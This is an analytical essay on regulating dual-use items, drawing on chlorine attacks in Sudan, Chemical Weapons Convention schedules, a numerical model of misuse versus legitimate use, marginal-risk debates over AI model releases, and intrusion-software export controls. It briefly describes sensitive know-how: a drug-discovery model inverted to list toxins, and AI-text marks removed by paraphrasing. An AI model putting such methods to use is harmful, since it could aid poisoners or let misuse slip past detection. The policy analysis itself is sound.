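# Labelling whole capabilities as safe or dangerous when risk depends on use

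## Rules about items, users and uses

Governments and companies often control a hazardous technology by classifying the technology itself. They list or rate a chemical, a bacterium, an AI model or a software tool, and that one classification applies wherever the item goes and whatever its owner does with it. Such a classification is a whole-item label, and an "item" can be anything classified this way, including published knowledge. These labels are fairly easy to apply because an official can usually check what an item is, but whether the item will hurt anyone depends on much else.

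Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water. The world makes, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. Chlorine is also a choking agent, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. People who inhale enough of it can die as fluid fills their lungs.

In October 2025 the French broadcaster France 24 published evidence that Sudan's army had again used chlorine as a weapon. Its journalists verified videos of an industrial chlorine barrel that an aircraft had apparently dropped on a military base north of Khartoum on 5 September 2024, and that had given off a yellow cloud. They traced the barrel to an Indian company, which had exported it to Port Sudan the month before. The company said it was intended "solely for the treatment of drinking water", according to EWN's *Sudan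 army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* (2025). That purpose was believable, since 17 million people in Sudan lack safe drinking water, according to Kimball's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (2026).

The failure probably occurred further down the supply chain. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks and worked with France 24, matched shipping records to a cylinder number visible in the images. It identified the likely route of diversion as the importer Ports Engineering, which is majority-owned by a company with ties to the army. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) includes an independent check of where the videos were shot. Sudan denies the attacks, and its national committee reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence of them.

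If France 24 is right, the chlorine was the same substance in the Indian factory, on the dock and under the aircraft. Labelling it "safe" would have been accurate for most of that journey but not the end, and strictly enforcing a "dangerous" label would have kept chlorine from the waterworks too.

### Capability, user, use and setting

Items like chlorine are usually called dual-use. In export law, the term means suited to both civilian and military purposes. Elsewhere, it is used more loosely for anything with both beneficial and harmful uses. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the Centre for Future Generations, takes the narrower sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and contrasts it with US rules on pathogen research, where the term extends to risks to public health, crops and the environment. The brief found that usage also differs for AI.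 A US executive order, since revoked, applied the term to general-purpose AI models, while the EU's AI Act does not use it.

Even with an agreed definition, the term "dual-use" would do little to distinguish one toxic chemical from another, because most are potentially dual-use. Applying it to a chemical indicates a problem but not where the problem lies. It helps to separate capability, user, use and setting. Capability is what an item can do, the user is whoever has it, the use is what they do with it, and the setting is the surrounding circumstances, such as the place, the quantity, the safeguards and whether there is a war. An item keeps its capability after a sale, but the other three can all change, and in Sudan they apparently did.

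Tear gas shows how much the setting can matter when the rest stays put. It irritates the eyes and airways in the same way wherever someone releases it. Police may lawfully use it against a riot at home. Used as a method of warfare it is a chemical weapon, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the global ban on them.)

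### Where a rule can attach

A rule needs something to take hold of, and the choice decides what an enforcer has to find out and when.

An item-based rule regulates a thing according to what it is, usually through a list or a technical threshold. Examples include export lists, pathogen lists and the computing thresholds in some AI laws. A large practical advantage of such rules is that a customs officer can apply them using a data sheet or a laboratory test, without asking about anyone's plans.

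User-based rules apply to the recipient rather than the item. They require the seller to know who the buyer is, and preferably who owns the buyer and who will receive the item next. An exporter would have learned little from the name "Ports Engineering" on an invoice without the company's ownership records.

Use-based rules apply to any item intended for a prohibited purpose. They cover items that nobody has thought to list yet, and they don't restrict legitimate users such as waterworks. Their weakness is that purpose is hard to prove, because it depends partly on what someone intends, and people who intend harm tend to claim some other purpose.

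The law can also wait until harm occurs and punish whoever caused it. Prosecutors can then work from actual victims and conduct instead of a forecast. But the victims have already suffered, and the threat of prosecution protects people only if would-be attackers or their suppliers take it seriously.

Finally, a rule can apply to the organisation that makes or handles the item, requiring it to keep records or admit inspectors whether or not a shipment looks suspicious. This lets the authorities learn about uses they would otherwise never see.

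### The general purpose criterion

The clearest purpose rule in law is the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. In the text the OPCW publishes, Article II starts with all "toxic chemicals and their precursors" rather than a list of poisons. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A precursor is any chemical that takes part in producing a toxic one. All of these count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

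The article recognises four permitted purposes. The broadest covers industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activity. The others are protection against toxic chemicals, military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare (such as the use of a poisonous rocket fuel), and law enforcement, which includes police use of tear gas.

The treaty makes prohibition the default and permission the exception, as The Trench points out, and does not describe forbidden purposes. A government therefore cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The ban also applies before any attack, so a cylinder of chlorine is a chemical weapon once an army has set it aside for gassing its enemies, while an identical cylinder on its way to a waterworks is not.

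A state can falsely claim peaceful intentions, but the condition on types and quantities partly addresses this problem. Inspectors can compare how much of a chemical a plant holds with how much its ordinary products need, and a large surplus is evidence against the stated purpose. The OPCW calls this the principle of consistency. The check works best where the peaceful use consumes a predictable amount, and it would not catch someone who diverts a small share of a very large legitimate supply.

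Part of Article II labels whole items. Munitions and devices "specifically designed" to kill or harm through toxic chemicals are chemical weapons, with or without their contents. A shell built to spread nerve agent has no civilian market, so labelling the whole item restricts very little legitimate use.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar structure. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs quotes Article I in *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under that article, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective "or other peaceful purposes". The wording depends less on the holder's intent than on whether a peaceful purpose could explain the holding. A laboratory may keep a lethal bacterium to test a vaccine,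 but vats of it would be harder to justify. Here too, a second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use. The convention itself lists no organisms, so the pathogen lists that laboratories work under come from other rules.

### Schedules that support the purpose rule

Inspectors would not know where to start with a rule based only on purpose, because a great many factories handle something toxic. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore adds three schedules, lists of toxic chemicals and precursors that trigger declaration and inspection duties. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

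Whether a chemical is listed depends on its danger, weighed against its ordinary commercial use. The table shows the listing criteria alongside examples from the OPCW's chart, *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018), and the inspection thresholds in the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

| Category | Legitimate use | Examples | Yearly quantity that opens a declared site to inspection |
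|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | Any, at a declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol, arsenic trichloride | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Possibly large commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | More than 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Varies | Many industrial products | More than 200 tonnes |

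Phosgene is a choking agent, like chlorine, but it is in the schedule with the highest threshold because large-scale commercial production counts against putting a chemical in either of the other two. The lists therefore already include a rough judgement about use, but it concerns the typical user and doesn't help an inspector assess a particular one. The last row covers plants that inspectors visit because of what the equipment could be made to produce, and its rule applies to the site more than to any chemical on it.

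The schedules have some legal force beyond paperwork. For instance, the treaty's definition of a riot control agent excludes any chemical listed in the schedules, so a police force could not classify sarin as one.

Thiodiglycol shows how the parts fit together. It is an ingredient of pen ink, as PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* mentions, and a precursor of sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, which blisters the skin and airways. Its listing in part B of Schedule 2 does not make it illegal. An ink manufacturer may buy it, store it and use it up. What the listing does is set off a series of duties, which the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lays down:

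- A state must declare any plant site that produces, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne in a year. The declaration covers quantities and also purposes: what types of product the site makes with the chemical, whether it sells to other manufacturers or to traders, and which countries it exports to.
- Above 10 tonnes, the site is open to inspection. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. They examine records and may take samples, and they look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, for figures that do not match the declaration, and for signs that someone has diverted the chemical to a prohibited activity.
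- Each state reports its total imports and exports of the chemical, country by country.
- Nobody may transfer it to a state outside the convention.

Listing an item thus leads to questions about quantity, site, purpose and recipient, and the item-based rules determine who has to answer them.

None of this existed in the 1980s, when the Dutch dealer Frans van Anraat sold thiodiglycol to Saddam Hussein's government. According to JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010), he sold 1,100 tons, and Iraq made it into mustard gas to use against Iranians and Iraqis. Prosecutors said the shipments came from Japanese producers through Italy, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Singapore, under labels like "flame retardants". Van Anraat admitted the sales but said he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry (Taipei Times, 2005).

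That is the standard difficulty with a dual-use chemical, and the present rules would have made the story harder to maintain. Even if divided equally over ten years, 1,100 tons is about ten times the yearly amount that makes a plant subject to inspection. The producers would have had to declare sales to a trader. Governments along the route would have had to report imports and exports, so anyone who compared one country's exports with the next one's imports should have noticed a mismatch if a shipment had been falsely labelled at one border.

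The Dutch courts could judge the sales only by their result and the seller's state of mind. In 2005 the District Court of The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not prove he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's summary, *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The appeal court found that he knew Iraq could and would use the weapons against its enemies, according to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, and raised the sentence to 17 years. Both charges concerned the same shipments, but what he knew about their use was enough only for the war crimes charge.

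### Chemicals the schedules leave out

Because the purpose rule does not depend on the schedules, a gap in them is less serious than a gap in an ordinary list of banned goods. Novichok nerve agents are the best-known example. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, and in 2018 attackers in England used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy (Arms Control Today, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The schedules did not yet cover these agents, but one intended for murder was already a chemical weapon under Article II. Member states added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Costanzi Research notes that the listing brought the agents under the treaty's declaration and verification requirements.

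Some governments give more weight to one part of the treaty than the other. In The Trench's view, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose rule, and this influences its position on chlorine.

Chlorine is on none of the three schedules. According to the same post, this is because the treaty's negotiators did not believe that anyone would choose it as a weapon again, and because the volumes traded would make any inspection system unworkable. The second reason would still apply if states reopened the question today. So the law fully covers chlorine, but the routine checks on thiodiglycol do not extend to it, and the misuse of a few barrels will probably be discovered only after somebody has released the chlorine.

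For such cases, the treaty lets any member state call for a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government's guide for companies, no state had ever initiated one when the guide was written. Human Rights Watch urged members to support an investigation of the Sudanese attacks that would include a challenge inspection. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States was still calling on Sudan to give the OPCW's staff unhindered access.

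## How a single label for many uses produces errors

Even a label that accounts for typical use, as the chemical schedules do, will be wrong about some uses. The size of the error depends on how common each use is and how much good and harm it does. A simple model can combine these factors.

### The loss from a single label

Each use c of an item has a share p (the fraction of the item's total use that it accounts for), a benefit b, a harm h and a net value v = b − h. For chlorine, disinfecting water has a large p and a positive v, while gassing a military base has a tiny p and a very negative v.

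These numbers depend on the setting as well as the item. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems while they run, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. It likewise denies that this risk is "an intrinsic scalar property" of a model, because the risk may change with deployment conditions.

A regulator with a whole-item rule can either allow the item for everyone or ban it. Allowing it gives an average result per use of Σ p·v, where Σ means "add up over all the uses", and banning it gives 0. A well-informed regulator allows the item if the sum is positive and bans it otherwise, so the best available label is worth max(0, Σ p·v), the larger of the two.

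A perfect use-based rule would allow exactly the uses with a positive v and stop the others, which is worth Σ p·max(v, 0). The difference is what the label costs:

Loss = Σ p·max(v, 0) − max(0, Σ p·v)

Let G be the total value of the uses that do net good and H the total net harm of the rest, both weighted by share. Allowing every use yields G − H. If G is larger, the regulator allows the item, and the loss is H, the harm that a finer rule would have stopped. This error is called under-inclusion because the rule leaves harmful uses unrestricted. If H is larger, the regulator bans the item, and the loss is G, the good that honest users would have got from it. This error is called over-inclusion because the rule restricts harmless uses. In both cases the loss equals the smaller of G and H.

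A single label causes no loss when all the uses fall on the same side. The shell built to spread nerve agent comes close, because its G is about zero. For most dual-use items neither total is negligible, so even a regulator who knows every p, b and h and picks the better label incurs a loss. For a given total of good and harm at stake, the loss is greatest when G and H are equal, which is also where a small mistake in estimating them can change the label.

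### Ten malicious users in ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 people want an item and 10 of them are malicious. Each honest user gains 1 unit of benefit, and each malicious user does 5,000 units of harm. These figures are made up, but many serious hazards follow the same pattern: nearly all users are harmless, and a malicious user can do far more harm than an honest user gains in benefit.

Open release produces 9,990 units of benefit and 50,000 of harm, for a net score of −40,010. A ban scores 0, so the regulator should ban the item. But the ban also denies the item to 9,990 honest people, so the label causes a loss of 9,990 units of benefit.

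Nobody has a perfect use-based rule. A regulator or company can usually manage only an imperfect check, such as asking for a licence or screening requests. Suppose a check passes 90% of honest users and 5% of malicious ones. The honest users who pass gain 8,991 units. On average, half a malicious user also passes and does 2,500 units of harm, leaving a net benefit of 6,491 units.

If the same check passes 20% of malicious users, two of them get through and do 10,000 units of harm. The score is then −1,009, and the ban does better. The break-even point is where 50,000q equals 8,991, with q the share of malicious users who talk their way past the check, so q is about 18%. Above that rate, the crude label does better than the finer rule.

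A strict check can still do worse than a ban. A check that passes a fraction r of honest users and q of malicious ones scores 9,990r − 50,000q, and a ban scores 0, so the check is better only if an honest user is more than about five times as likely to pass as a malicious one. A check that passes only 5% of malicious users but turns away 80% of honest ones scores −502. Anyone who proposes replacing a ban with a check therefore needs to know both error rates.

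With a single malicious user among the 10,000, the results look quite different:

| Policy | Ten malicious users | One malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | −40,010 | +4,999 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Check passing 90% of honest and 5% of malicious users | +6,491 | +8,749 |
| Check passing 90% of honest and 20% of malicious users | −1,009 | +7,999 |
| Perfect use-based rule | +9,990 | +9,999 |
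| Loss from the better whole-item label | 9,990 | 5,000 |

Open release now scores +4,999. The regulator would be right to label the item "safe" if the only alternative were a ban, but the label hides 5,000 units of harm, most of it avoidable. The better check improves the score by 3,750, and even the check that was worse than a ban in the first case improves it by 3,000.

This happens because the check is now being compared with open release instead of a ban. It loses about 1,000 units by turning away a tenth of the honest users, and makes up for that loss if it prevents a fifth of the expected harm. It could therefore let through almost 80% of malicious users and still do as much good as harm. A check that is much too weak to replace a ban may be well worth adding to an item that everyone agrees is safe on balance.

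With two malicious users, open release scores −2. A difference of one person in ten thousand therefore changes the label from "safe" to "dangerous", and no regulator knows the number of would-be poisoners or hackers nearly that precisely.

The share of each use can also change after the regulator has set the label. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies may game thresholds or definitions to escape a stricter category. They add that general-purpose AI systems are hard to place in any one category.

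### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, treat the same problem from the side of the person choosing an intervention. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To judge a proposed restriction, they multiply two ratios:

- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. In the example with ten malicious users it is 50,000 ÷ 9,990, or about 5.
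- The Targetedness Ratio measures how much harder the restriction hits misuse than use. It is the share of misuses that the restriction catches, divided by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake, with an adjustment for how badly it affects each. (The paper's prose puts this ratio the other way up, but in its equation a higher number is better.)

The better check blocks 95% of malicious users and 10% of honest ones, so its Targetedness Ratio is 9.5 and the product is about 48. A product above 1 means the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys.

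The product is a good test of whether a restriction beats doing nothing, but it can mislead someone choosing between restrictions. The worse check has a product of 40. A ban treats everybody alike, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and its product is only 5, yet the ban was the better choice by 1,009 units. Applying the test to the change from one restriction to the other avoids this problem. Going from the worse check to a ban prevents another 10,000 units of harm and destroys another 8,991 of benefit, a ratio of 1.1, so the change is barely worth making.

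Blocking good uses and failing to stop bad ones can both affect people who are not directly involved. Anderljung and Hazell point out that if academics lose access to the most advanced models, society becomes worse at scrutinising those models. They also cite an estimate by Microsoft and Google researchers that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. That much spam would make email much less useful to honest people.

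Finer rules are also over-inclusive and under-inclusive. An image generator's filter on violent or sexual requests might refuse any prompt containing "breast stroke" and accept "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid". Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to catch mostly innocent requests, which is to be expected whenever misuse is rare. In the worked example, the better check turns away 999 honest users for every 9 or 10 malicious ones, but it is still worth having because each malicious user it stops would have done so much harm.

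#### When to restrict the capability itself

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the harm reaches victims, and society responds. Restricting the capability is usually the bluntest option because it comes before the facts that distinguish use from misuse are available. A question about the best ways to hack a certain network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and a chatbot's developer often can't tell which. Someone who acts later can look at what the person made and did with the answer. Partly for this reason, police spend more effort on finding and punishing crimes than on keeping people from the means to commit them.

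The paper nevertheless argues for restricting capabilities in some circumstances, such as when defences further along the chain are weak. It is difficult to defend against a nuclear weapon, and deterring its use by threatening retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to keep the weapons from spreading. In the model, later defences reduce h, the harm per malicious user. If they cut h from 5,000 to 500, open release with ten malicious users would score +4,990 and a ban would be unnecessary. Where no such defence exists, h is not reduced, and the main remaining option is to control access.

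Another circumstance is that the harm is large. Sometimes it outweighs the benefit, as with DeepNude, an application that removed women's clothing from photographs, and the aim is to make the program useless. Anderljung and Hazell also include harms that are large in absolute terms, even if the benefits of legitimate use are greater. They argue that designing a well-targeted restriction takes a fixed amount of effort, which is more worthwhile when more harm is at stake.

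In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that proposes new molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, and reversed the penalty by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Few people would want to ban the program, because it also helps to find medicines. But an attacker could release a poison almost anywhere, and would be punished only after people had died.

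Anderljung and Hazell would therefore keep such models on the developer's servers, block outputs above some level of toxicity and let researchers working on antidotes apply for approval. They concede that a determined group could train its own model, and MegaSyn's developers built it from public data and software. They think controls on ingredients and on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more. That seems right, because someone must still make a molecule before it can poison anyone.

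The assessment is different for spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. A phishing email can look much like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too. The recipient's security software also has a chance to catch a phishing email after it is sent. The paper favours measures at the capability stage that help people later in the chain, such as logging suspicious requests or marking text so that others can recognise it as AI-generated. These measures barely affect honest users and so have a high Targetedness Ratio, though someone could remove a mark by having another AI system paraphrase the text.

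### Marginal risk

The h in the model should count only the harm that the item adds. This is the marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the item and the risk without it. If an attacker could have done the same damage with something already on the market, stopping this item would not have saved anyone.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought to prominence in AI the idea of assessing how much risk a model adds to what already exists. It concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The internet contained the same accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic that these models could give, yet some people took the models' ability to give it as proof of danger. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an analyst should identify the threat, work out the existing risk and defences,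 and only then look for evidence that open models add risk. The analyst should also ask how easily society could defend itself against any added risk, and state the assumptions made. They found that six of seven published studies of misuse had left out part of this analysis.

Their two trial assessments reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected such assessments to change as models improved. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models could be tuned to a specific person, needed little skill to use once tuned, and in some cases ran on a phone.

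The baseline can matter as much as anything about the item. Suppose the ten malicious users in the worked example could do 90% of their damage with existing tools. Releasing the item then adds only 500 units of harm for each of them, and the net value of open release rises from −40,010 to +4,990. The label changes from "dangerous" to "safe" even though the item and its users are the same.

Consistency requires the same subtraction for benefits. If the honest users could also get 90% of their benefit elsewhere, the score is −4,001 and the item is "dangerous" again. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only risk. It provides no method for weighing marginal benefits against marginal risks, so it cannot determine whether to release a model.

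Measuring marginal risk requires two estimates, one without the model and one with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario in which attackers have no language models, and draws its probabilities from historical frequencies, incident reports and experts. It then adds the language model and measures the change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the result should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reported that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing tools.

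### A baseline that rises with every release

Once a developer releases a model, its capabilities become part of what is already available to people. The next developer can then compare a new model with that one, and the developer after that can compare theirs with both.

Suppose each release is allowed to add up to 5% to the risk left by earlier releases. If every release adds the full 5%, each one passes the test, but the risk doubles after 15 releases and is more than four times the original after 30. Measuring against a fixed starting point would have shown the rise after the first few releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines: a pre-AI baseline assumes only the technology of, for example, 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers' policies were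 inconsistent about which baseline they used.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models "a slippery slope". It objects most strongly to the comparison for open-weight models because, unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded the weights.

The number of developers matters too. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post also notes that a company can get past a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed.

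One passage in the discussion of *Marginal Risk is BS* considers three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The outcome depends on whether the first such AI is safe. On those assumptions, the chance of disaster is about 89%, and it is still about 86% if one developer drops out. Each developer could correctly say that its own marginal risk was about three percentage points, even though the three together made disaster very likely. The probabilities are only illustrative, but the arithmetic shows that a small marginal risk does not imply a small total risk.

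Companies have written such comparisons into policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published AI safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) described the earlier framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

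A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already use the rival's model, strict safeguards on one's own burden honest users and protect hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The company must also be able to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and developers have trouble assessing even their own. The argument doesn't work for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it.

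The paper says an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. It also compares the situation to that of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Every mine owner could claim to have made no difference, but some courts would hold them all liable.

Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure for deciding about a single item. A government that banned every product an attacker might use, regardless of the alternatives, would lose a great deal of benefit for little protection. But a series of decisions based on marginal risk puts no upper limit on the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk and compare marginal risks with that. It adds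 that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable, so the total need not rise with every release. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed the lack of a shared baseline among the field's open problems.

### When a crude rule is cheaper

The model so far leaves out the time and effort of deciding. Somebody has to read the application, and the applicant has to write it and wait.

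In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a command whose content lawmakers fix before people act, and a standard as one whose content an adjudicator works out afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, because officials must do the research in advance. Standards tend to cost more each time someone uses them, because drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court then has to decide.

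Writing a rule takes the same effort whether it settles ten cases or ten million, while judging cases individually takes more effort with each one. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. For a rare item, a government may do better to wait and judge the few cases that arise, unless the potential harm is too great to wait.

The worked example shows how much effort judging each applicant can take before a blanket policy becomes better. With ten malicious users among 10,000 applicants, perfect judgement would gain 9,990 units over a ban, or just under 1 unit per applicant. If judging an applicant uses up more than that, the ban is the better policy. For the check that passes 90% of honest and 5% of malicious users, the limit is about 0.65 units. With only one malicious user, the check must be compared with open release instead of a ban. It gains 3,750 units over open release, so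 the limit falls to about 0.38 units per applicant.

Chlorine is traded in such large volumes and misused so rarely that inspecting every shipment would cost a lot for each attack prevented, even if each inspection were cheap. This favours leaving most chlorine transactions alone and supports the treaty negotiators' choice to leave chlorine off the schedules.

Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning is settled only after they have acted. This matters more for the people who supply the chemicals than for a poisoner, who already knows that poisoning is illegal. A sales clerk can check a substance against a list, but a clerk told to make only "reasonable" sales may approve a bad order or turn away honest customers to be safe. Turning them away recreates the over-inclusion that case-by-case judgement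 was supposed to avoid.

Rules take less work to apply than case-by-case decisions, but that doesn't by itself justify labelling whole items. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates when a law gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion come from a lack of fine distinctions, which lawmakers can write into a rule in advance. Comparing a one-word label with a careful hearing changes both the timing and the level of detail, so it makes rules look cruder than they have to be.

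The rules for thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in pen ink, are more detailed than a single label. The duties they impose depend on the tonnage at a site and on whether the recipient's country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a plant manager can look all of this up beforehand. Each distinction takes effort to write, learn and enforce, and is worth including if it reduces the loss from the label enough to justify that effort. It can do so only if officials can verify it. Inspectors can weigh a stock of thiodiglycol, but if the rule depended only on the buyer's stated purpose, any buyer could claim to be making ink.

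## Export control lists and technical thresholds

Export lists mostly describe properties that a laboratory can check, such as a chip's speed or a chemical's identity. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the main list of dual-use goods, the Commerce Control List. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons.

### How an item gets an entry

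Many entries start as international agreements. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement negotiate common lists, and each member then writes them into its own law. Three similar groups cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods. Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Every member must agree, including Russia, and members can usually add items only once a year. They have also promised not to direct the arrangement against any particular state. The United States can also write entries on its own, as it did for AI chips.

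Each entry has a classification number. In 3A090, the number for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, which in export law refers to technical information. The entry then lists the technical parameters that determine whether a product belongs there, followed by one or more reasons for control, such as national security, anti-terrorism or regional stability.

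Each reason for control applies only to some destinations, so an exporter finds the item's number, reads off the reason and checks it against the destination. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that the regional stability control in 3A090 applied only to China when the Bureau first wrote the entry. That control did not require a licence to export the same chip to Germany. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* sets out the licence exceptions for the entry, one of which covers replacement parts.

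Goods that match no entry on the control list are classed as EAR99. They usually need no licence unless the destination, buyer or purpose triggers another rule, such as a catch-all control on unlisted items.

A listed item may still be exported under a licence. When someone applies for one, the Bureau considers who will use the item and for what, so listing only determines who has to apply. But the Bureau can also announce in advance that it will presume applications should be denied, and then the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the item is listed.

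### Intrusion software

Software was a problem for export lists long before AI. The United States restricted exports of encryption programs in the 1990s and loosened the rules in 1996. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, it was clear by then that the controls had made innocent internet users abroad less secure and had achieved little.

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added an entry to their control list aimed at the spyware that companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. To qualify, the software must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

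The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement listed the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, because anyone crossing a border with an infected laptop would then have become an exporter.

Security researchers objected that the controls on intrusion software described their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that gets past a program's protections and makes it run instructions from outside. Companies also hire penetration testers to find weak points by breaking into their networks, and these testers use tools that generate and control such code. Even a technical explanation sent to a foreign software maker might count as technology for developing intrusion software, in which case the flaw would stay open while the researcher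 waited for a licence.

The Bureau proposed its version in May 2015. The rule would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and would have presumed denial for products with certain capabilities, including support for "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The Bureau received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The Bureau dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

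In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, and cyber incident response involves sharing information about an attack with those dealing with it. The members also narrowed the wording on tools, from those for operating or communicating with intrusion software to those for its "command and control".

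After these changes, whether someone needs a licence to export a description of a software flaw depends on why they are sending it. A researcher may send it to the software's maker without a licence, but selling the same description to a spyware company is still a controlled export.

The United States brought its own entries into force in March 2022, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception allows most trade in these tools without a licence, subject to limits on both user and use:

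- It excludes heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.
- It excludes most government users in a longer list of countries of concern.
- In countries such as China and Russia it also excludes most private users, though banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can still qualify, as can exports for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
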